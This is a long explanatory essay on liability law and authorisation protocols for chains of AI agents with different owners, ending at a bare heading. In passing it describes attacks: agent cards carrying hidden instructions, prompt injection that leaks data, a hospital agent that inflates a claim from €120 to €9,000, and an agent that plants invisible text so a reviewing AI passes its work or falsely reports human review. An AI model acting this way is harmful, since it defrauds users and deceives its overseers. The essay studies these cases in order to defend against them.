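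The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024, which countries can enact in whole or in part. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system for that purpose. But the other party can't rely on an action if that person couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known this.

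If a misplaced digit led Ana's assistant to agree to €8,500 instead of €850, the broker should see that she can't have expected this, and the rule would protect her. The rule wouldn't help if the assistant agreed to €850 when €750 was possible, because a poor bargain is an ordinary risk of having someone else negotiate. The model law also doesn't decide who bears a loss further down the chain. It attributes each agent's actions to the party that uses it, so each contract still binds only neighbouring parties.

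### Data protection in the European Union

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives Ana and her mother rights that don't depend on having signed anything. A company that handles personal data on another's behalf, called a *processor*, needs written permission before it brings in another processor. It must impose the same data-protection duties on the new processor by contract, and it remains fully liable to its own client if the new processor fails to meet them. The regulation requires both a flow-down clause and something close to a firebreak.

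A processor that uses the data for its own purposes, such as training a model, becomes legally responsible for that use. Health records have extra protection. Anyone harmed by a breach can claim compensation directly from the firm responsible, and if several firms are responsible for damage from the same processing, each is liable for all of it. Ana could claim her €20,000 from the translation firm, and the broker's €5,000 would no longer limit her claim.

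The broker's legal role is open to dispute in Ana's case, because the rules for processors assume a client with legal duties of its own, and the regulation exempts people who, like Ana, handle data for purely personal reasons. Claimants must also prove actual damage, since the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a breach of the regulation alone isn't enough. And a firm outside Europe may ignore a European judgment.

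### When an agent pays too much

Suppose Ana lived in the United States and gave her assistant a $900 limit, but it paid a $1,400 invoice. If a thief had taken the money from her bank account, Regulation E, the federal rules for consumer payments, would often limit her loss to $50, provided she promptly reported a stolen card or code. Regulation E's limits apply only to payments she didn't authorise.

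Under the official commentary on Regulation E, a consumer who gives someone else her card or codes is responsible for everything that person spends, even beyond what she allowed, until she tells the bank that the person may no longer use the account. The commentary doesn't mention AI agents. Ana bears the extra $500 if the assistant's provider counts as the other person, and also if the assistant is merely her instrument, because then she made the payment herself. The case is harder if a fraudster hijacks the assistant to make a payment, because she never meant to give the fraudster access.

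Credit cards work much the same way. Federal law caps a cardholder's loss from unauthorised use at $50, but someone she has given the card to usually has enough apparent authority to bind her. She also has a right to dispute a charge for something that never arrived or wasn't what the seller agreed to deliver. That right would help if the translation never came, but not if it cost too much.

Businesses have less protection. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code governs most large transfers between them. If a bank follows a commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith, the customer may have to bear the loss from a payment it never authorised. The customer can avoid the loss by proving that the order came neither from anyone it had entrusted with payments nor through access it controlled. An American broker would find that hard to prove if its own agent had used valid credentials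 to pay the wrong firm.

Under all these rules, the loss tends to stay with whoever gave the agent access to the money. Ana can try to get the $500 back from the broker, and a signed mandate stating her $900 limit would help show that the broker knew her assistant had no authority to pay more. Otherwise she has to seek the money from the company that supplied the assistant.

### What AI companies and Congress offer

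AI companies try to keep such losses with their customers. Dickinson Wright quotes one large provider's updated commercial terms, under which a business customer is "solely responsible" if the AI makes a mistake. Software contracts also commonly cap the supplier's liability at the past year's fees. If the translation firm rents a model on such terms and the model misreads a dose, the firm can't expect the model's developer to cover what it owes. This is partly reasonable, because the firm chose to use the model on medical records and could have had a human check them. But only the developer can inspect or retrain the model.

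These terms bind only those who accept them. Ana's mother has no contract with the developer, so the terms don't stop her from suing it for negligence or a defective product. American courts have begun to consider such claims. In 2025, a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies go forward, according to Dickinson Wright.

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, on 1 October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it would apply federal hacking law to anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes damage by hacking. Developers would be civilly and criminally liable if they had reason to know that an agent could hack and didn't take reasonable precautions. The bill doesn't cover broken promises or overpayments,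 so it would help Ana only if somebody's agent broke into a computer system.

The bill has not become law. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey dated 18 November, still lists it among the proposals the next Congress might take up. Bills lapse if they haven't passed when the present Congress ends in early January, so the senators would have to reintroduce this one. The firm expects a divided government to make the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain.

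### Whether liability makes written intent unnecessary

Strong enough liability could reduce how much Ana's assistant needs to write down. A broker that had to pay for all the harm it caused would have its own reason to find out what she wants, and would take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. This is roughly how things work for some of her wishes. For example, if the translation arrives on Saturday, she notices at once, knows whom to blame, and can hold back part of the price.

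Reuse is very different. Suppose she has a 50% chance of ever learning that the records leaked. If she does learn of it, she has a 20% chance of tracing the leak to the translation firm, because the clinic or a pharmacy might also have been the source. A broker that has accepted full liability can then pay a quarter of the harm. On average, it pays

€20,000 × 50% × 20% × 25% = €500.

The broker therefore has no financial reason to take a precaution that costs more than a fortieth of the harm it prevents. With full insurance, the average payment rises to €2,000, but that is still only a tenth of the harm, because insurance doesn't help anyone notice or trace a leak.

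A wrong dose falls in between. A pharmacist might question it, and anyone can compare the translation with the original. If it injures Ana's mother, she may be able to sue the translation firm for negligence even without a contract with it. Keith reports that she would generally have to show that the firm owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable precautions, and that this failure caused her injury. The firm could reply that the reviewing agent passed the page and that the doctor should have questioned the dose. The panel Keith covered also found no straightforward answer in existing law for cases where no person intended an agent's harmful act.

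Uneven liability also shifts effort toward the duties that are enforced, as Holmström and Milgrom described. An owner that reliably pays for late delivery and almost never pays for reuse will instruct its agent to deliver on time. Written terms can't make reuse visible either, but they can require logs or an inspection.

Courts also need to know what the parties told each other. In *Hadley v Baxendale*, an 1854 English case, a carrier was late with a mill's broken crankshaft, and the mill stood idle until the replacement came. The court refused the owners their lost profits because they hadn't told the carrier that the mill would stop without the shaft. English and American courts still generally limit damages to losses foreseeable when the parties made the contract. Ana's assistant got her a better price by hiding the clinic visit, but probably gave up her claim for a missed appointment.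 To keep that claim, it would have had to mention the visit before the broker agreed to the price.

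## What protocols and credentials pass along the chain

Contracts help Ana mostly after something has gone wrong, but a credential can prevent some of the harm. For example, if her assistant's credential limits payments to €900, the payment system can refuse an invoice for €1,400. How far down the chain such limits apply depends on what each agent sends the next when hiring it.

### One request, step by step

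Ana's assistant first has to find a broker's agent. Under the messaging standard A2A, an agent usually publishes an *agent card* at a fixed address on its owner's website. The card lists what the agent can do, how to reach it and how to log in. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, which documents the card's fields, marks the agent's name and description as required but not its provider, so a valid card may leave out who owns the agent.

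Cards can also be fake. *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), describes cards that copy a trusted agent's card but change the address, and cards with hidden instructions for the model that reads them. Version 1.0 of A2A, from March 2026, specifies how to sign a card. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the card since the key's owner signed it, but not that the broker is honest. A2A has no standard registry, so the assistant needs to get a list of brokers from somewhere else, such as a marketplace.

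The assistant then sends a message, which usually opens a *task* with an identifier, a status and a history. The message can contain text, files, links or structured data. The assistant never sees the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan, because A2A treats that agent as opaque, as Ghumare explains.

The text of that message could include everything Ana wants, but A2A has no field for describing the work. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out that the receiving agent has to infer the work from the text, so security software between the two companies has nothing definite to check. AGNTCY develops identity software for agents and so has an interest in finding such gaps, but it quotes the specification at length. When the broker's agent hires the translation agent, it writes a new message in its own words, and A2A doesn't require it to include Ana's.

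Each agent also has to prove who it is, which is called *authentication*. Many use OAuth, the standard that lets an app read someone's calendar without getting her password. The app instead receives a *token*, a piece of data that lists what its holder may do. OAuth is cumbersome between companies because an agent normally has to register with every partner in advance. AGNTCY describes a draft standard that would let an agent identify itself with a web address its owner controls.

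*Authorisation* then decides what the agent may do. A2A requires a check on every operation but leaves the rules to each agent's owner. An agent that lacks a permission can pause its task and ask for it. An agent in the middle of the chain can pause its own task and pass the request up until it reaches a person. The translation agent could ask this way whether it may show the handwritten pages to a human. But A2A doesn't define what an approval covers, how long it lasts or how to withdraw it. Agents may not assume that an approval covers later messages in the same task.

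The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects agents to the tools and files they need for their work. Authorisation was optional in the Model Context Protocol (2025). MCP's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) require each server that uses authorisation to accept only tokens issued for that server and never to forward a token it has received. If the broker's server needs a file from Ana's online storage, it has to get a separate token there.

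Payments use separate protocols. *Provable Authority* (2026), a proposal for checking authority in transactions, describes the main ones. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records the user's consent in signed *mandates*. Each mandate contains a hash, a short code computed from the transaction's contents, so that nobody can attach it to a different purchase undetected. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, standardises an agent's checkout, and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a merchant verify which agent it is dealing with. Prakash's *AIP* (2026), a design for agent credentials, mentions another, Mastercard's proposed Verifiable Intent, which covers purchases by agents.

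This kind of mandate can prove that Ana approved €850 for the broker. The broker then pays the translation firm from its own account, and her mandate does not apply to that payment.

### Recording who acts for whom

The crudest way to let Ana's agent read her files is to give it a token that names only her. South wants to end this practice because nobody can later tell her actions from her agent's.

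OAuth has had an alternative since 2020, called *token exchange*. An agent presents its token to an authorisation server, the service that issues tokens, and receives a new one that names both the user and the agent acting for her. If that agent hires another, the next exchange can add another name. At the end of Ana's chain, the token would contain something like this:

- user: Ana
- acting now: the translation agent
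- before that: the broker's agent
- before that: Ana's assistant

The standard allows an exchanged token to record the original chain in nested names, as Muruaga (2026) finds in *Bounded Agents*, although a server can leave the names out. Prakash, by contrast, writes that an exchanged token has no record of the chain. Under the standard, services must base their decisions only on the user and the current agent, and treat the earlier names as informational only.

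Muruaga objects that recording a chain doesn't narrow the permissions passed along it. Even when the record lists every agent, the translation agent can hold the same permissions as the assistant. An authorisation server can issue a narrower token, but nothing forces it to do so at every link.

The server is also a problem, because both sides of each exchange have to trust it. A company can run one for all its own agents, but Ana, the broker, the translation firm and the review firm don't share one, and setting one up for a single job would cost more than the translation.

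A token's contents are fixed once a server issues it. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) instead treats each delegation as a contract term with conditions that software rechecks at every use, such as an expiry time or a requirement for secure hardware. The method adds these conditions to an existing permission system, so it works better for an organisation that controls that system than for a chain of agents with different owners.

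### Permissions that the holder can narrow

A *capability token* lets an agent narrow a permission before passing it on, without contacting a server. The best-known kind is the macaroon, which researchers at Google and elsewhere introduced in 2014.

Suppose Ana's online storage issues a macaroon for her records. The storage service has a secret key *K* and a function *F* that turns a key and a text into a code. Nobody can work backwards from the code to the key. Each restriction produces a new code:

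*s*₀ = *F*(*K*, "read Ana's records")

*s*₁ = *F*(*s*₀, "only until Friday")

*s*₂ = *F*(*s*₁, "only the medical pages")

The assistant receives the first two texts and the code *s*₁. It can add the third text and compute *s*₂, which it passes on with all three texts. The next agent can add more restrictions but can't remove one, because that would require an earlier code, which it didn't receive. When someone presents the macaroon, the storage service recomputes the codes from *K* and checks that the last one matches the code in the macaroon.

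This works well as long as only the storage service checks the macaroon. If the broker or the payment company also wants to check it, that company needs *K*, which would also let it make a new macaroon with no restrictions, as Prakash points out.

Biscuit, a newer format, solves this with digital signatures. A private key creates the signatures, and a public key can only check them. Each holder adds a signed block of restrictions to the token, and anyone with the issuer's public key can check the whole chain. In Prakash's tests, each block added 340–380 bytes, and checking a chain of five delegations took less than a millisecond.

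Both formats can enforce *attenuation*, the narrowing of permissions at each link. If *S*ᵢ is the set of things an agent at link *i* may do, the rule is

*S*ᵢ₊₁ ⊆ *S*ᵢ.

No agent can pass on a permission it doesn't have. Muruaga divides the scope into permitted resources, permitted actions, permitted kinds of data and forbidden combinations of actions. At each link, the new agent gets only the resources, actions and data that appear in both its employer's scope and its own role, and it must avoid every combination that either one forbids. If a criminal takes over the translation agent, they can do only what that agent was allowed to do with Ana's accounts and files.

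The rule doesn't keep total spending within Ana's limit. If the assistant has permission to spend €900 and gives two brokers permission to spend €850 each, both permissions are within its scope, but together they allow €1,700. Prakash's budgets have the same limitation, because each one caps a single token and another system has to keep the running total. *Provable Authority* proposes reserving the amount against an overall limit before issuing a single-use credential. Every payment must then go through one record, which is easier to arrange for Ana's own bank account than for spending by several companies.

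Narrowing a permission can also reveal its original limit, because whoever checks a chain of blocks has to read all of them, including the first. If a broker's agent receives a permission narrowed from €900 to €850, it can see that Ana would have paid €50 more and use that in the next negotiation. The assistant should wait until both sides have agreed on a price and then issue a new mandate for exactly that amount.

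### The claim that grew from €120 to €9,000

Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (*Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, 2026) tested how well such protections work across several links. They built a medical reimbursement system at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), using invented data and four parties. A client starts a claim, the patient's agent states what it authorises, the hospital's agent validates the claim and the insurer's agent decides on it.

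The prototype protected each request in three ways. The calling agent signed a statement of who it was. A second record contained a hash of the authorised terms (such as the maximum amount and the treatment), the path through the agents, an expiry time and a single-use number. Each agent also signed every request it sent.

Donno and colleagues then tried 15 kinds of tampering, including impersonation, altered amounts, unexpected agents in the path and the reuse of old requests. The system rejected 14 but accepted a change that added "approve reimbursement" to what the patient's agent had allowed the hospital's agent to do. The software checked that the right agents appeared in the right order, but it lacked the attenuation rule, so it never compared one agent's permissions with those of the agent before it.

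Donno and colleagues ran this test on the path checker alone, and they warn that an outsider without the system's secret key couldn't have made the same change to a complete request. They also chose the 15 attacks themselves, and the software responds to each in the same way every time, so 14 out of 15 isn't a detection rate.

A separate experiment exposed a more serious weakness. The second record, which held the authorised terms, was protected by a code like the one in a macaroon, and the parties that created or checked the record shared the key to that code. Donno and colleagues gave the key to the hospital's agent and let it cheat. The agent raised the maximum from €120 to €9,000, recomputed the hash and the code, and signed the new request with its own genuine key. The request passed every check, including those in the insurer's application.

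The code worked as intended. A valid code proves only that someone with the key produced it, not which holder did or that the terms are still the ones the patient's agent set. A shared key protects a group from outsiders but not from its own members, and in a cross-owner chain the members have conflicting interests.

Proof from the originator would prevent this fraud. If the patient's agent signed "at most €120" with a private key it never shared, and the signature travelled with the claim, the insurer could check it with the public key. The hospital's agent could still delay the claim, drop it or ask for less, but a request for €9,000 would fail. Donno and colleagues list two other options: signed statements at every link, and tokens that a holder can only narrow. All three add work in managing keys and policies. The full set of checks took about five milliseconds, not counting the network,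 so speed isn't the obstacle.

An originator's signature doesn't prove that the claim is true. The hospital could sign a €120 bill for a treatment that never took place. If the company behind Ana's assistant holds the key and signs on her behalf, the signature proves that the company's software approved the payment, not that Ana did.

Donno and colleagues also fixed the path in advance, and every party knew the path. Ana's assistant doesn't know which translation firm the broker will hire, so it can't list the agents in order beforehand. It could instead sign a general rule, such as that the broker may pass the records to at most two firms.

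### The confused deputy

An agent can cause harm without forging anything if it acts as a *confused deputy*, a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. Computer scientists have known about this problem since the 1980s. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, find that it recurs with AI agents because a person may make the request, a separate program may choose the action and a third system may hold the credentials.

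Suppose the broker's agent can open all of the broker's customer files. While working on another job, a translation agent asks it for "the glossary from last week's medical job", which includes names from Ana's records. The storage system releases the glossary because the broker's agent is allowed to read it. Each check was correct, but none tested whether the translation agent was entitled to Ana's file. MCP's ban on forwarding tokens prevents some versions of this mistake. A more general remedy is to make the broker's agent use a permission tied to the current job instead of its own broad access.

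Permissions that are harmless separately can also be harmful in combination. In Muruaga's example, an agent is allowed to read confidential documents and to send email. A company might reasonably allow either one, but an agent with both can send the documents to a stranger without exceeding either permission. Checking each request by itself can't prevent this, so Muruaga's system records what an agent has already done and blocks forbidden combinations.

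To test these controls rather than the model's judgment, Muruaga inserted the attacker's request directly after the agent's first legitimate step. On AgentDojo, a public set of attack tests, between 75% and 100% of attempts to leak data succeeded without the controls, depending on the area, and none succeeded with them. With the controls, agents also completed fewer of their legitimate tasks, by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another. Muruaga both developed and tested the system, and its guarantee holds only if the list of forbidden combinations is complete.

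Ana's assistant needs such a combination to do its job, because it reads her mail to find out about the clinic and sends messages to brokers. If it read an agent card with hidden instructions to attach her mail, its permissions would let it comply. A rule against writing to outsiders after reading private data would prevent this, but the assistant could no longer hire anyone. The rule has to be more specific, for example that the assistant may send the 400 pages and nothing else.

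Such rules are also hard to apply across companies. At the translation firm, one agent may read the pages and another may deliver files to customers who buy training data. The forbidden combination then happens inside the firm, and the firm's owner profits from it and controls the system that would have to block it.

### Which proposals are in use

Several proposals aim to let the last agent in a chain, or whoever receives its request, check where the authority came from. The table compares four that have published designs, and most of the comparison follows Donno and colleagues. *HDP* (2026) stands for Human Delegation Provenance, AIP is Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol, and APS is the Agent Passport System.

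| Proposal | What it adds | What it leaves open | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIP | A signed chain of permissions that each holder can only narrow | A running total of spending | Internet-Draft, open code, tests by its author |
| HDP | A record that links each delegation to a person's approval | Narrowing, which it leaves to each application | Published design that asks for reports from users |
| APS | A signed link to the principal, narrowing, and a ledger against reuse | An official way to use it with A2A | Internet-Draft, with an experimental A2A connection |
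| Muruaga's system | Limits on combinations of actions | Chains without a trusted party that sees the whole session | Open code, tests by its author |

*AAuth-Protocol* (2026) would have agents sign every request with a key tied to their token, so a stolen token would be useless without the key. The paper is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that sets many internet standards. Being an Internet-Draft doesn't imply IETF approval.

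The tests behind these proposals are mostly small. Prakash's design rejected all 600 attempts in one test, which repeated six attacks 100 times each. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six. The other two broke rules specific to Prakash's design, a limit on the chain's length and a required note on the purpose of each link, so tokens without those rules could not catch them.

*Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) compares three ways to record a delegation chain across companies. In two of them, only the hired side signs each link, so a thief with the translation firm's key could forge a job from Ana's broker. In the third, the hiring side must sign too, so the thief can't forge the job with that key alone. This third design records both sides' agreement to a link more strictly than any proposal in the table.

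Ending a delegation is also difficult. If the assistant dismisses the broker, the firms below it should lose access to Ana's files, except any that the assistant also hired directly. The review *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system called VERA that follows this rule, letting an agent keep its access as long as one independent route of permission remains. AIP mostly relies on tokens that expire within an hour, which may be too soon for a person who needs two days to work on the handwriting.

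### Whether any standard reaches back to the person

Two reviews from 2026 find that nothing in general use traces authority back to a person across several links. In April, *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) found no deployed standard for verifying such chains. In September, Surapani and colleagues found few documented deployments that reliably did three things from end to end: trace each important action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated, and let them contest it afterwards.

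Some existing protocols and credentials partly support delegation between agents with different owners. Token exchange is a finished standard that can name everyone in a chain, which works for agents inside one company but not between companies that share no authorisation server. A2A can pass a question up to a person but doesn't define what the answer means. An AP2 mandate can be traced back to the user's signature, but it covers a particular transaction rather than everything that follows from it. Biscuit tokens have working software in several programming languages, but Prakash notes that two companies using them separately have no common way to read each other's tokens.

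The public evidence therefore supports the claim for chains like Ana's. The versions of A2A and MCP released after April don't change this, and the newer proposals are still drafts. A group of companies could have built something private that neither review found, but Ana's assistant couldn't use it with a broker it had just met.

Ordinary practice is even further behind than the standards. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identities, while 45.6% use shared keys for them. *HDP* cites a 2025 index in which only one of thirty deployed agent systems signed its requests. Prakash cites a 2025 security scan that found no authentication on any of about 2,000 MCP servers. These figures are about a year old, and signing has probably spread since.

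Better technology may not be enough, because a chain that anyone can verify also shows who is in it. A broker that hides its suppliers so that customers can't go around it has a reason not to provide such a chain. The assistant could insist on a verifiable chain, but while few brokers offer one, it would have fewer quotes to choose from.

### What a mandate can express

Ana's assistant could enforce several limits with existing tools. Her payment service can reject any payment above €900. Her online storage can give the broker read-only access to only the 400 pages and end that access on Friday. If everyone used AIP, a maximum of two delegations would let the broker pass its access to the firms it hires and stop those firms from passing it further.

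These limits protect Ana's money and storage better than they protect the records. Read-only access keeps an agent from changing the originals but not from copying them. After Friday, the translation firm can send its copies to anyone without using her credential.

A credential also can't express "a translation the authorities will accept". When a request arrives, the software can check whether the amount is below €900, whether the page is one of the 400, and whether it is still before Friday. It can't check whether an official will accept the marriage certificate the following week, because that depends on his judgment and on rules that the payment service doesn't know. The assistant can replace part of this requirement with something checkable, for example by releasing the money only after a review firm has signed the translation, but the signature doesn't show how carefully anyone read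 the translation.

Designers have tried to pass the purpose of a delegation along the chain. AIP rejects a link without a note on why the delegation happened, but "translation job" is enough. In Muruaga's system, the person who starts a session declares an objective and the resources and actions it requires. Software can hold agents to the declared resources and actions. AGNTCY concludes that the objective helps a person who has to approve something, but that later systems can't check a request against it because it is free text.

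A signature could still help preserve Ana's wording. If the assistant signed "no use beyond this job, including training" and every agent had to pass on the signed text, the broker couldn't change it to "confidential" on its order form without anyone noticing, although the translation firm could still ignore the restriction.

An agent can learn more about what Ana wants by asking a question than by reading its permissions. Under A2A, the translation agent can pause at an illegible dose and ask what to do. But A2A also lets the broker's agent answer without consulting Ana's side, and the broker may prefer not to wait for them because the deadline is Friday.

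## How to check work done by another owner's agent

A signed mandate can stop the broker from charging Ana too much, but it can't show whether the translation is right. Her assistant has to check that before the payment goes through, and it has never dealt with the firms involved.

### Results and processes

To check the result, the assistant looks at what came back. For example, it can run a program that compares every number in the 400 pages with the original. To check the process, it has to find out how the agent did the work, including which model it used, whether a human read the handwriting and where the files went. Some of Ana's wishes, such as no guessing and no reuse, concern the process, so the assistant can't tell from even a perfect translation whether the firm respected them.

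Tomašev and colleagues consider process checks essential for long or critical tasks, although they cost more. Inside one company, such a check may only require reading the logs. Another owner has good reasons to refuse to share its logs. They could reveal trade secrets, such as how the firm prompts its model and orders its steps. They could also contain other customers' data, which privacy law may forbid the firm to share. A broker's logs would also name the suppliers that the broker wants to hide. Even full access might not be enough, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always match how it reached its answer.

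### Signed reports up the chain

Tomašev and colleagues propose a way for an agent to check a chain without inspecting every link itself. The broker's agent monitors the translation agent and sends Ana's assistant a short signed report, which might give a quality score of 0.87 and the computing time used. The assistant checks the broker's own work, then checks that the broker verified the translation firm's work. It judges whether the broker is good at checking, perhaps by relying on an independent body's certification of the broker's procedures, rather than inspecting the translation firm directly. In a longer chain, each agent checks the next one in the same way.

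This keeps the assistant's job manageable, but the report can go wrong at several points. The translation agent can claim that a human read the handwriting when nobody did. The broker's agent can pass that claim on without checking it, or it can discover the truth and accept a discount to keep quiet. The certifier may have examined the broker's procedures in spring and know nothing about this job. In each case, the report reaches the assistant with a valid signature.

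Signed reports can be unreliable simply because signers skip some checks. Suppose each signer does its check on four jobs out of five, independently of the others. In a chain with three signed reports, all three checks then happen on only about half of the jobs (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%), and the assistant can't tell which jobs those are.

The reports can also expose the broker's suppliers, because under Tomašev and colleagues' proposal the broker would deliver the finished work with a statement signed by the translation firm. They suggest a trusted service could replace names with pseudonyms. The assistant would then have to rely on that service to confirm that the translation firm exists and isn't the broker under another name.

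Signed reports still have some value to Ana because the broker can't later deny having vouched for the work. That would help her if the dispute reached a court.

### Dividing a task until each part can be checked

Tomašev and colleagues would also change how an agent divides a task. Under their rule of "contract-first decomposition", an agent may delegate work only if someone can verify the outcome precisely. If a piece is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the agent keeps dividing it until an available check, such as an automated test, can verify each part.

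Parts of Ana's job are easy to split into separate tasks. The assistant can make the doses one task and test whether every number and unit matches the original, and it can do the same for the spelling of names. But splitting the work doesn't make it easier to verify a doctor's remark that Ana's mother "tolerated the treatment poorly", because a single sentence can be as hard to judge as a page.

Dividing a job can also hide faults that only show when the parts are put together. If 400 agents each translate one page, every page may pass its own test even though her mother's name is spelled two ways across the certificates. Each part also needs its own agreement and check, and an €850 job leaves only about €2 per page to pay for everything. Tomašev and colleagues accept that below a certain size, a task costs less to do directly than to delegate this way.

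Some work stays hard to check however finely it is divided, and designers have to decide how to handle it. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) lets agents earn money only from tasks whose requirements a machine can verify, which excludes open-ended creative work and research. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing agent markets, sends subjective output such as written text to a human reviewer, its slowest and most expensive kind of check.

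A third option is to replace what the client wants with something measurable. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a family whose agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a trip. The family wants a hotel that suits them. Since no formula can express that, both sides agree in advance on an AI model and a prompt that will rate hotels from photos and reviews, and the contract requires a rating of at least 7 out of 10. The agency's agent can't get a better rating by asking again, because the system records the first answer. But a hotel rated 8 could still be wrong for a grandmother who can't climb stairs.

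Ana's request for "a translation her doctor can rely on" would likewise be reduced to matching numbers, consistent names and a score from a reviewing model. An agent paid by those measures has little reason to flag a suspicious dose in the original, since copying the dose unchanged makes the numbers match.

### How large a bond has to be

If the assistant can check only some of the work, it can increase the penalty for agents that get caught. One way to do this is to require a *bond*, which is money that an agent's owner puts up in advance and loses if a check finds that the agent broke the agreement.

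Suppose a final review by a human costs the translation firm €50. If the firm skips it, it keeps the €50 whether or not anyone finds out. If *p* is the chance of detection and *B* is the bond, skipping the review costs the firm *p* × *B* on average, so honest work pays only if

*B* > €50 / *p*.

With a 40% chance of detection, the bond must exceed €125. With a 10% chance, it must exceed €500, which is more than half of Ana's budget and as much as the firm earns from the whole job.

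The more pages the assistant rechecks, the more likely it is to find a serious mistake. Suppose that without the human review, 10 of the 400 pages contain one, and that a second translator would recognise it on sight. If the assistant has 20 random pages retranslated, it has about a 40% chance of finding at least one bad page. With four random pages, the chance is about 10%. Retranslating the extra 16 pages costs €20 at the translation firm's own rate of €1.25 per page, and reduces the necessary bond by about €375.

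Mistaken accusations make bonds much less attractive. Two good translators often disagree about wording, so honest work will sometimes fail a check. If the probability of this is *f*, the bond must exceed €50 / (*p* − *f*). With a 10% chance of detection and a 5% chance of a false accusation, the bond must exceed €1,000. An honest firm would then lose an average of €50 per job to mistakes, as much as the review costs, and would presumably add this to its price. The forfeited money probably shouldn't go to the party that does the checking, because that would give it a reason to make accusations.

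Bonds also tie up capital. A firm with 100 open jobs and a €125 bond on each would have to lock up €12,500. Withholding the €500 fee whenever a check fails would deter the translation firm as much as a €500 bond.

These bonds only deter; to compensate a customer, a bond has to cover the damage, which can be far larger than what the agent saved. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes such a scheme for agents that change other companies' databases and files. An agent may act only if its bond covers the largest possible payout on that action plus all its other open jobs. When something goes wrong, the system first tries to restore the data, then uses the bond to pay for what it couldn't restore. In a test on a simulated database, this cut uncompensated harm by about half, compared with permission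 checks and repair alone.

Their scheme excludes leaks of private data, because nobody can undo a leak or say in advance how much harm it might cause. It therefore wouldn't cover the reuse of Ana's records.

It also needs someone to dispute false claims. A challenger posts a bond, which it loses if it is wrong, and wins the other side's bond if it is right. If each bond is €125 and inspecting the work costs €25, a challenger can expect a profit only if its chance of winning is above 60%. Ana might challenge anyway, because she cares about the translation. A stranger looking for profit wouldn't, unless he already suspected something was wrong, and Bindschaedler and colleagues concede that low-value jobs may attract no challengers.

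### What each method proves

Bonds depend on some check to trigger them. The main candidates prove quite different things.

| Method | What it proves | What remains open for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Escrow | The money exists, and neither side can simply take it | Who decides whether the work is good |
| Third-party audit | An auditor signed a verdict | How much the auditor read |
| Repeated execution | Several agents gave the same answer | Whether they made the same mistake |
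| Trusted hardware | A particular program ran unaltered | Whether the program translates well |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A stated computation produced this output | Whether it was the right computation to run |

*Escrow* means that a neutral party holds the payment until the job is done. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) proposes using it to manage the financial risk of agents. The customer puts the fee in escrow before work starts. An evaluator then examines the evidence, and the fee goes to the hired agent or back to the customer. This protects each side from a counterparty that disappears with the money or the work, but it leaves the evaluator with the hard part, which is judging whether the job was done properly.

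*TessIndex* (2026), a proposed identity system for agents, releases payment only after several independent verifiers agree that the task ran. The agent produces a signed receipt for every call to a tool or a model. In Ana's case, 400 receipts could show that a model processed all 400 pages even if its output for every page was wrong.

Ana's reviewing agent is already a third-party auditor, but it is reluctant to upset the broker. It also has a weakness that human reviewers don't share. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a dishonest agent can hide instructions in its work to manipulate the AI that checks it. For example, it could add invisible text to the translation instructing the reviewing agent to pass every page. Audits can also test the agent instead of the job. In Baxi's design, agents are tested at random times, and a test becomes more likely as time passes since the last one. The design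 also allows a chain to take on a task only if its weakest member is certified for the task's level.

With repeated execution, the assistant could have three agents translate the same pages and keep the answer that at least two agree on. If each agent misreads a given dose 5% of the time and their mistakes are independent, at least two will be wrong only 0.7% of the time. If all three run on the same model, they may make the same mistakes, and the error rate could stay near 5% at triple the price. Some versions, which Tomašev and colleagues call verification games, pay only the agents in the majority. These would suit Ana poorly because she prefers a gap to a guess, and an agent that left a gap for an illegible word would earn nothing if the other two made the same guess.

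Trusted hardware can confirm which software is running before the assistant sends it any records. Ciliberto and colleagues add a stronger control by running the hired agent inside a sealed environment called the Airlock. Before each action, the agent must prove mathematically that the action keeps to the contract. A small program checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails. In their travel example, the agency's agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The Airlock blocks the booking because the hotel doesn't have the required rating. This check requires no information about the commission.

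The Airlock could stop the firm from keeping a copy of Ana's pages, which neither a bond nor an audit can do. This would require that the translation agent could read the pages only inside the Airlock and send text only to her assistant. Like other sealed environments, the Airlock wouldn't cover human helpers and would depend on secure hardware. Both sides also have to trust the descriptions of what each tool does. The design covers one agent under one contract, so it doesn't yet extend to a broker that hires others.

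A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. The translation firm could prove that it produced the text with the promised model, without disclosing the model. This answers the trade-secret objection to process checks, though Tomašev and colleagues expect such proofs to add delay and computing costs. They also worry that reliable checking could become a luxury, and want mandatory minimum checks for work such as handling health data.

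### RAILS

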